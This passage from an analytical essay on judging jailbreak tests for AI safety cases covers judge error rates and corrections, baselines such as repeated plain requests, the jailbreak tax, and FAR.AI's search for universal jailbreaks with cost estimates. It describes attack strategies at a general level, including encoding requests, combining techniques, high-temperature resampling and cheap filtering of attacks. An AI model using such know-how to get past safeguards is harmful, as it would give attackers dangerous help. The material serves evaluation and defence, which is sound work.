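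The best judge was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The first set came from JADES's own developers, but JADES also did best on the second, which came from a competitor. The StrongREJECT rubric was second on both. Judges that relied on a single overall verdict from a language model did noticeably worse.

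The FPR of 3.9% was measured on the second set, which contains no refusals. A judge should rarely mistake a plain refusal for harmful help, so its FPR would be much lower on a model that refuses nearly everything. The 3.9% figure therefore doesn't show that the judge is too inaccurate to measure a success rate of 0.5%. A false-positive rate means little unless the developer also says what kinds of harmless response the judge was tested on.

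A judge can also report nearly the right total while making many mistakes. In the second set, people counted 73 of 330 responses (22.1%) as successes. One of the weaker judges missed about 18 of these and wrongly counted about 30 others, so it would have reported 25.8% (own calculation). A tester who compared only the totals might be satisfied, even though about 48 verdicts were wrong and the errors might not cancel out on another model.

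*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. For example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger model.

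Differences in the samples explain much of the gap between the two studies. For the audit, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The four judges were also older, specialised models, not current general-purpose ones. The audit is good evidence that such judges cannot tell real successes from false ones among flagged responses, but it doesn't measure their accuracy across all of a model's responses.

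Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some harmful behaviours, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three (88.1% against 89.3%).

An automated judge can also miss successful jailbreaks. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person counted 494 successes and the judge counted 402, with 342 responses in both counts, so the judge missed 31% of what the person considered successes. The sample included every response on which the judge's five repeated verdicts had split, so the judge was probably more accurate on responses outside the sample. On the split responses, it agreed with the person no more often than chance would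 predict, which suggests that repeated verdicts could be used to select responses for a person to read.

A judge can also miss a harmful answer because of how it is presented. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested judges on harmful responses whose style or surrounding text had changed while the harmful content stayed the same. Even for the most robust judge, the share of harmful responses it missed rose by 24 percentage points in one condition. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that performs well on plainly written answers will recognise the same content after an attack changes how it is presented.

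### Correcting a measured rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for t gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge marks 5% of jailbreak attempts as successes and has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 20%, the corrected success rate is 3.8%.

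The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore use an interval that includes this uncertainty. If m is the measured rate, n the number of responses in the test, n₀ the number of harmless responses that people labelled and n₁ the number of labelled successes, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + t² × FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁ ) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

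Suppose the 5% came from 2,000 independent attempts, and the developer estimated the error rates from 200 harmless responses and 100 successes. The 95% interval for the true success rate then runs from 1.1% to 6.6%. If the developer treated the error rates as exact, the interval would run from 2.6% to 5.1% (own calculation). More attempts would hardly narrow the wider interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having labelled only 200 harmless responses.

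The correction also requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rate on the labelled responses as in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its language-model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. Across eight open-weight models, the measured rate of unsafe responses to jailbreaks was 18.65%. If a tester corrected that figure using an FPR of 30%, measured only on unusually difficult responses, and an FNR of zero, the formula would give a "true" rate of −16% (own calculation). A negative result is a sign that the judge wrongly flagged a larger share of the safe responses in the labelled set than in the test. A smaller mismatch would bias the estimate without making it negative, so the tester could miss the error.

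Maple and colleagues excluded one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because the judge could not assess it properly. Three models also appeared safer under attack than without one, and they give the judge's behaviour as one possible reason.

Comparing two systems is riskier still if the developer measures the judge's errors on one system and uses them to correct the results for both. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting for the judge's error rates on the first system raises its measured success rate from 46% to the true 50%. Applying the same error rates to the second system raises its rate from 60% to 73%, so the false gap between the systems grows from 14 percentage points to 23 (own calculation).

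Correcting a measured success rate for the judge's errors involves dividing by Youden's J, which is 1 minus the judge's false negative and false positive rates. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. In a test of biology knowledge, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for different models in that subject could put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that wrongly ruled out a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

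A developer who only wants to show that the true rate is below a threshold can convert the threshold into the rate the judge would measure there, instead of correcting the measured result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that does this and adds a margin for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 20%. The measured rate for a model exactly at the threshold would average 2.8%. With 2,000 attempts and labels for 500 harmless responses and 100 successful jailbreaks, a model passes at the usual 5% significance level only if its measured rate is below about 1.6%. Even a perfectly safe model would usually fail, because false positives alone would give it a measured rate of 2% on average (own calculation).

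Labelling 5,000 harmless responses instead of 500 would raise the cut-off only to about 2.1%. A judge with fewer false positives would help far more. Feng, Shen and colleagues also show that if the judge is poor enough, the developer does better to rely on the human labels alone.

### What good validation looks like

To validate the judge, people first label responses without knowing its verdict or, ideally, which model and attack produced them. At least two people should label each response, using written criteria, so that the developer can report how often they agree. In one of the sets Mu used, three people labelled each of 400 responses. Their agreement, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*, was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If experts often disagree about what counts as a success, part of the judge's apparent error may come from the labels.

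The rate of agreement between the judge and the labellers can be misleading when successes are rare. If 0.5% of responses are successes, a judge that never reports one will agree with the labellers 99.5% of the time. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by including many apparent successes in their sample of 600 responses, on which their judge and the labellers agreed 89.0% of the time. Developers should publish the FPR and FNR separately, or at least a statistic such as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

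The sample also has to include responses that the judge did not flag. In the worked example, suppose people read all 10 flagged responses and a random 300 of the other 1,990. They confirm seven of the 10 and find one missed success among the 300. Scaled up to all 1,990, that one miss becomes about 6.6, which brings the estimated total to 13.6 successes, or 0.7% of attempts. Even if they found no misses among the 300, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses could still be successes, twice the published success rate of 0.5% (own calculation). Reading more of the responses that nearly counted as successes, or that received different verdicts when judged repeatedly, would find misses more efficiently, but the developer would then have to weight the results to match the whole test.

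Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. A safety case also needs them broken down by domain, because recognising a working exploit takes different knowledge from recognising a dangerous chemical procedure. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical method for analysing all these factors together. It estimates how scores depend on who graded the response, which AI model wrote it and how long it is. It can distinguish a judge that consistently favours one AI model from a judge that makes random mistakes, which an overall agreement figure can't do. The examples use simulated data, so the method's value for jailbreak tests is unproven.

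Nguyen and colleagues advise using one judge to guide the attack and a different one for the final score, since the attack may raise its own judge's score without getting useful help. They also recommend recording the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold. If the developer switches to a different language model as judge, the rubric's earlier validation no longer applies.

The FNR on a well-protected model is the hardest figure to obtain, because such a model produces few successes to test the judge on. If people find 20 real successes and the judge missed four of them, its FNR is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 8% to 42% (own calculation, Wilson method). Dividing those 20 between five domains would leave almost no information about any of them. A developer can collect more successes by running the attacks with some safeguards switched off. The judge's results on those responses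 are useful only if successes against the full system look similar, but an attack that has to get past more filters may well produce answers that are harder to recognise as successes.

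## What should the success rate be compared with?

Even if the judge in the worked example made no mistakes, the 3% success rate (6 of 200 requests within ten attempts) would need a baseline. Suppose the developer had also run the tests below (the results are invented).

| Test | Result | What it adds to the 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, one attempt each | 0 of 200 succeed | Asking directly once doesn't work |
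| Plain requests, ten attempts each | 5 of 200 succeed | The attacks add little to asking repeatedly |
| Same attacks, no safeguards | 120 of 200 succeed | The safeguards stop about 95% of what would otherwise work |
| Same attacks, previous model | 12 of 200 succeed | The new model may be harder to attack |
| Search for the six harmful answers with existing tools | 4 of 6 found | Only two successes gave the attacker anything new |

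The right baseline depends on the developer's claim. To show that its filters work, a developer should compare the success rate with the rate from the same test run without safeguards. If the claim is that releasing the model adds little danger, the comparison should be with a search using existing tools. A model with no filters could pass that second comparison.

### Asking without an attack

Sending a request in its original wording shows what someone with no jailbreaking skill would get. For a fair comparison, the request should be sent as many times as the attack was tried.

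In the comparison described above, Chu and colleagues gave each of the 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts at every request but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests, and the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each, with the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the answers, set to 2.0. At least one response succeeded on 83% of requests, while most of the other jailbreaks in the first comparison had scored below 60%.

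The five-point difference between 83% and 88% means little because the two figures come from different judges, so repetition could account for most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage. The 83% doesn't show that the model was dangerous, though, because many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless.

The experiment changed both the number of attempts and the temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two in another experiment, using 100 requests, two sizes of Llama 2 and 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. Success within 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. If a request's chance rises from zero to 2% per attempt, the single-attempt average barely changes, but the request has a 63% chance of at least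 one success in 49 attempts (own calculation).

A developer should therefore run the plain baseline at every temperature customers can choose. If the product fixes the temperature, a result at 2.0 doesn't apply to it.

Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new jailbreak to show that it beats repeated plain requests, or a tougher baseline that varies the wording at random each time. In a safety case, the same baseline can test any claim that jailbreaking takes rare skill. The claim fails if plain requests succeed nearly as often as the attacks, because an attacker then only needs to keep asking.

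### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares responses to plain and attacked prompts using a measure called the *Resilience Gap*. It is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share of safe responses to the same prompts under attack (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

A program applied every attack tactic to each of 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. The same judge scored the responses of 39 open-weight models with and without the attacks. On average, the share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. No model did better under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade.

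The gap doesn't show how safe a model is to begin with. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses both without attacks (59.3%) and with them (52.9%). A developer could shrink the gap by making the model worse at refusing harmful requests made without an attack. Anyone who publishes the gap should also publish both rates, as Goel and colleagues do.

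The result also depends on which tactics the testers include, because each counts equally. The two strongest tactics had a large effect and the weakest almost none. Suppose one tactic lowers the share of safe responses by 60 points and 19 others do nothing. The gap would be 3 points (own calculation), but an attacker would use the tactic that works. Goel and colleagues state that the benchmark is not a risk assessment, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark also covers only single messages in English.

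A single judge can have different error rates in the two conditions. When Goel and colleagues validated their judge on attack prompts, it missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. In the main test, it flagged only 20.1% of responses to plain prompts, so its false-positive rate there must have been lower than 29.7%. Extra false positives under attack may therefore account for part of the gap, while missed successes would make the gap look smaller. MLCommons describes these error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Like Chouldechova and colleagues, MLCommons (2026) now recommends checking the judge separately for each family of attacks.

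The gap can also be negative. In a smaller test by Goel and colleagues, which used prompts that combined text and an image, one of the five models was safer under attack than without it. A model may recognise an attack more easily than a plain request, or the attack may garble the request so that the model can't give a harmful answer. If garbling is the cause, the result is not evidence that the safeguards work.

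### The same attacks without the safeguards

A low success rate can come from good safeguards or from bad attacks. To find out which, a developer can run the same attacks on a model without safeguards.

An early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on filters trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a random tenth of the prompts from a bug bounty programme against several versions of a system. They counted a response as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as the answer from a model without safety training.

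| System | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a filter on inputs | 2% |
| Refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

Someone who saw only the 0.5% might conclude that the safeguards had stopped 99.5% of the attacks. But 84% of the prompts failed even on the model without safety training, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. A better estimate of the share that the safeguards stopped is

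1 − (success rate with safeguards / success rate without)

which comes to about 97% here (own calculation).

Sharma and colleagues also tested newer filters, this time against attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. The success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5% with the filters. The starting rate was much higher than the 14% in the first test, largely because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed against a model without safety training. The criteria for success also differed. The filters let through about 4% of otherwise successful attacks in the first test and less than 6% in the second (own calculation). These shares are close, but a reader who saw only the final rates, 0.5% and just under 5%, might think the second system was almost ten times worse.

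The developer should also run both systems on harmless requests. The filters that achieved 0.5% belonged to a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Blocking 44% of messages at random would cut a success rate of 14% to about 8% (own calculation). The later chemical weapons filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but jailbreaks still succeeded against them just under 5% of the time. Quoting the 0.5% success rate alongside the 0.38-point rise in refusals would describe a system that nobody tested. Refusals also rose more for questions about chemistry than the average over all traffic shows, so students and chemists are affected more than other users.

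FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish results both with and without their mitigations. The result without them indicates what someone could do with stolen weights. If a model looks safe only because it knows little, a low success rate doesn't show that the same safeguards would be enough for a more capable successor.

FAR.AI illustrated this with four older models. OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 scored between 70% and 75% on a test of related knowledge and Gemini scored 45%, so a failure of o1's safeguards would probably have been worse. GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 on the test and complied with 50% of the requests. FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it tested their knowledge with questions mild enough for the guarded models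 to answer. It also chose its risk thresholds arbitrarily, so the results don't establish that any of the models was safe.

### Is a jailbroken answer as good?

Comparing a jailbroken answer with the one the model would give without safeguards also shows how useful the jailbreak is. Sharma and colleagues' half-detail rule is a rough version of this comparison, and the results depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers required half the detail, nine of 113 reports from testers contained successful answers to more than six of the ten target questions. When they required full detail, no report had more than five successful answers.

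Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality directly. If B is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without safeguards, and J is the share of jailbroken answers that are correct, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

A model that falls from 90% correct to 45% has a tax of 50%.

Few people can check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They made some models refuse by using an instruction or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects, and the model refused 92.8% of them. To make sure the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions,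 and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but the loss of accuracy, which the paper calls the jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The success rate alone would not have shown most of this difference. The tax alone is also incomplete, because it leaves out refusals. If a jailbreak gets answers to 95% of questions and 10% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets correct answers to 9.5% of the questions.

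Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that, as models improve, it gets harder for a developer to argue from the results above that jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be dangerous. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. The researchers tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

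Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible, and still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. An attacker can also choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less than average. With the strongest jailbreak in the test, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

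Some of the tax remained. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test with a longer agentic task, some jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. The multiple-choice format may also understate the loss, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%, but the loss is 36% after subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn from both scores (own calculation).

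The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Nikolić and colleagues had already found jailbreaks with almost no tax in weaker models. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability in a safety case. That advice seems right. Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on long tasks, but the evidence for a large tax there is limited, and models keep improving.

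### An earlier system or a rival

Developers often compare a new system with the one it replaces. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four sets of Anthropic's filters this way. They paid outside testers for jailbreaks and counted the *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions at the half-detail threshold. The rates below are vulnerabilities per thousand queries sent by the testers, so they can't be compared with shares of attempts or requests.

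| Filters | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | Customer traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single filter for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. Its 95% interval, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, includes the rates for all the other systems (own calculation).

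Other things changed along with the filters. The previous generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the filters. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the scoring rules. Those changes probably helped the testers, which would make the newer filters look worse than they are. But queries no longer used up the testers' credits, and if testers therefore sent more queries, the success rate per query would fall without any improvement in the filters.

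The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions at the half-detail threshold, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The choice of predecessor can also exaggerate an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, a nearly eightfold reduction. But their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the reduction from that baseline is about a third. Two of the newer systems refused even less traffic than the production system.

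Comparing rival models raises similar problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes testing four companies' models "under identical conditions" to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A fair comparison requires the same requests, budget and counting rule for every model, and a judge that is equally accurate on all of them.

Comparing two models on the same attacks can still be unfair if testers developed the attacks against only one of them. Suppose each jailbreak in a large pool has a 10% chance of working on either model, independently. A developer collects the jailbreaks that worked on the old model and replays them on the new one. The old model scores 100% and the new one 10%, although they are equally vulnerable. Collecting the jailbreaks that worked on the new model would reverse the result. Sharma and colleagues give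 a similar warning about their improved filters, which did well on prompts that testers had written to defeat the earlier prototype. A fair comparison requires new attacks on both systems, with the same effort spent on each.

A jailbreak success rate no higher than a predecessor's or rival's supports the claim that the new safeguards are at least as good. It doesn't show that they are good enough, since the other system may have been easy to jailbreak. If the new model is more capable, an equal success rate may mean more danger, because each successful jailbreak gives the attacker better help.

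### What the attacker could do anyway

A jailbreak matters less if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Nikolić and colleagues point out that testers often can't say whether an internet search would have worked as well.

Anthropic makes this comparison the first step of the draft severity scale that it published for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

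- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone who knows the jailbreak can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can find out about it.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. The jailbreak's score for added capability falls if the model produces many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

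Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. A developer who uses this baseline therefore has to give its date and list the tools it includes.

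The hardest choice is whether to include other companies' models in the comparison. An attacker can use them, so leaving them out would overstate what the jailbreak adds. But if they are included, one poorly protected model makes similar jailbreaks count as less severe for every other developer. Each company could then argue that its own weak safeguards add little to the danger, even though attackers would be worse off if all the companies improved theirs.

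The baseline also depends on the attacker. A jailbreak may save an expert only an afternoon of searching but give a novice an answer they would never have found. In the invented results at the start of this section, existing tools produced four of the six harmful answers. If only an expert could have used those tools, all six successes would still have given a novice something new.

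## What does it show when no jailbreak is found?

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 static attacks on the flagship models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. How much finding none supports a developer's safety case depends on which attacks FAR.AI tried, how it scored them, and what another attacker might do instead.

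A single successful jailbreak proves that safeguards can fail, but safeguards may still be vulnerable after withstanding any number of attacks. FAR.AI accepts this limitation in its Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that it thinks every frontier model should withstand. A model that fails the standard lacks safeguards that competitors already use. Timm and colleagues state that a model may pass and still be insecure, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack.

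### 1,500 attacks on four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts, since companies patch prompts that circulate widely. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks.

For the random search, a program assembled 1,000 of these combinations. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work and leaving out those that don't. The red-teamer didn't tailor the 500 to any particular model or domain, so an expert could probably do better against any one of the four.

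Running every attack on all 360 requests against four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts (own calculation), so FAR.AI used the three-stage filter described earlier. The stages used 8, then 24, then all 72 requests in each domain, with a final threshold of 75%. The first stage took 240,000 attempts. FAR.AI applied the filter separately to each model and domain, so an attack could be dropped in chemistry but still advance in cyber.

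| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Plain requests that succeeded within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 of 360 |

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

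The expert-chosen attacks make the zeros more convincing. They raised the share of universal jailbreaks about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini but found none for the other two models. However, across the two weaker models and five domains, the expert's attacks tended to do best where the random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds.

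A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful help. According to the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol did so on one cyber request that FAR.AI sent ten times without any jailbreak. The filter also discards any attack that works on fewer than half of the first eight requests. An attack that reliably got answers to a quarter of the chemical requests would almost always fail this filter and add nothing to the published count.

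### How common could universal jailbreaks still be?

By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of attacks drawn this way could still be universal. If the program were equally likely to draw each of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If the true share were 0.1%, or 100,000 jailbreaks, a search of this size would still find none 37% of the time (own calculation).

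Luck doesn't explain the difference between the two pairs of models. If universal jailbreaks were as common for Fable 5 as for Gemini, at 1.8%, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 would be less than one in a million. But the test can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because the true share could be 0.2% for one and zero for the other.

The expert's 500 attacks can't be added to the random combinations to get a tighter bound from 1,500, because the rule of three assumes random draws and a person picked these 500. They are good evidence about what this red-teamer would find by continuing in the same way. Neither set gives a bound on the success rate of attacks that use a technique outside the 67.

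### What "more than $14,200" means

FAR.AI also reports results in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker with their toolkit would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain. The attacker draws attacks at random and tests them one at a time. The cost is roughly the product of three factors:

- **the price of an attempt**, which depends on the length of the prompt and the answer and on what the company charges;
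- **the number of attacks tried before one succeeds**, which is higher when universal jailbreaks are rare or when most of them are near-copies of each other;
- **the number of attempts spent on each attack**, which the attacker keeps down by trying each one on 8 requests first and dropping it unless it works on at least half.

An attack that survives the first 8 requests is tried on 103 requests in total. Suppose that 5% of attacks are universal, 10% survive the first 8 requests, each attempt costs 10 cents, and there are no near-copies. The attacker would try an average of 20 attacks and make an average of 17.5 attempts with each, for a total of $35 (own calculation).

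The figure of 103 requests comes from a power calculation. With that many, an attacker has an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% risk of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. FAR.AI's final test used 72 requests per domain, which would lower the chance of confirmation from 80% to about 65% (own calculation). The dollar figures are therefore based on a more careful test than the one that produced the counts, and an attacker who sent only 72 requests would spend a little less.

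The estimates run from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is an exception because the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

The better-known figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini come from a simpler calculation, which divides what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The two methods can give different results for which domain is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, while the estimate for a single attacker makes it the most expensive of the four domains that have a figure. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, which only the single-attacker estimate discounts.

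If the search finds nothing, the second factor is unknown. Timm and colleagues then assume that universal jailbreaks are as common as the data allow, which by the rule of three means about one attack in 333. Any lower share would make the search longer and more expensive, so the result is a lower bound on the cost. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that bound is more than $14,200 in every domain. It assumes that at least one of the 100 million combinations is a universal jailbreak, since otherwise the search would fail no matter how much was spent.

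Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This claim is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost and some attackers would spend less. If one attack in 333 were universal, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one before spending the average amount, and a 26% chance within the first 100 attacks (own calculation).

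The bound may also be too high. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for an attacker who runs all 103 requests on every attack. Dropping weak attacks early cut the estimated cost for Grok and Gemini by a factor of between 5 and 11, and it should save even more on a model where almost no attacks survive the first 8 requests. With 8 attempts per attack instead of 103, the same formula would give a bound of about $1,100 (own calculation, assuming the same price per attempt). That is 5 to 11 times the figures for Grok, while FAR.AI announced a difference of "over a hundredfold".

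The bound is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok (for biology), whatever each company charges for an attempt, so readers can't use it to rank these models either.

### Could the judge have missed one?

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as its judge. The model gave each response three scores, for how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. A response had to pass all three tests to count as a successful jailbreak. A strict rule like this produces few false positives but misses more successful jailbreaks.

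Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses to validate the judge. They were not specialists in chemistry or biology, so they checked whether an answer was specific enough to act on, not whether it was correct. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.80). The judge's false-positive rate was 2.3% and its false-negative rate was 23.6%.

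Those rates were calculated after reviewers corrected some of the labels. At first the judge and the labellers disagreed on 84 responses, which gave the judge a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a false-negative rate of 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label, and agreed with the judge on 18 of them. Nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which the judge and the labellers had agreed, although some of those labels were presumably wrong too. Reviewing only the disagreements can remove errors from the judge's record but can't add any, so it tends to make the measured error rates too low.

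The choice of responses also matters. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge had accepted about half of the sampled responses. Of those it had rejected, 28% were real successes. If 28% of rejections were also wrong in a test where the judge rejected 80% of responses, it would have missed slightly more than half of all successes (own calculation).

Misses on this scale make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. At the published error rates, an attack needs a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. An attack that works on 54 of the 72 requests, and so should count as universal, would be credited with about 42 on average and would almost never pass.

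In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes, or a third. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score 67% on average. If the misses were independent, it would reach the 54 of 72 needed to count as universal only about 8% of the time (own calculation). The finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology might therefore be due more to successes the judge missed than to the model's resistance.

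There is evidence against that explanation. The same judge passed ten of the expert's attacks in biology on Grok 4.3. If each had only an 8% chance of passing, the expert would have needed around 120 perfect biological jailbreaks to get ten passes. More likely, the judge misses a larger share of successes for some attacks than for others, perhaps because of how the answers are written. The one-third figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 23% to 46%. At the lower end, a perfect jailbreak would average 77% and usually pass.

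Judge errors probably don't explain why the two models had no universal jailbreaks in any domain. Timm and colleagues recalculated the results with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and neither model had a universal jailbreak at any of them. Even at the judge's error rate for biology, a perfect jailbreak would score above 60% most of the time.

Nobody has measured the judge's false-negative rate on well-protected models. The validation sample contained 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, and none from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first round, the labellers counted five of the GPT-5.5 responses as successes, while the judge had counted none of them. In the second round, the reviewers decided that none of the five was a success, which left no successes from either model on which to test the judge.

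### Which safeguard stopped the attacks?

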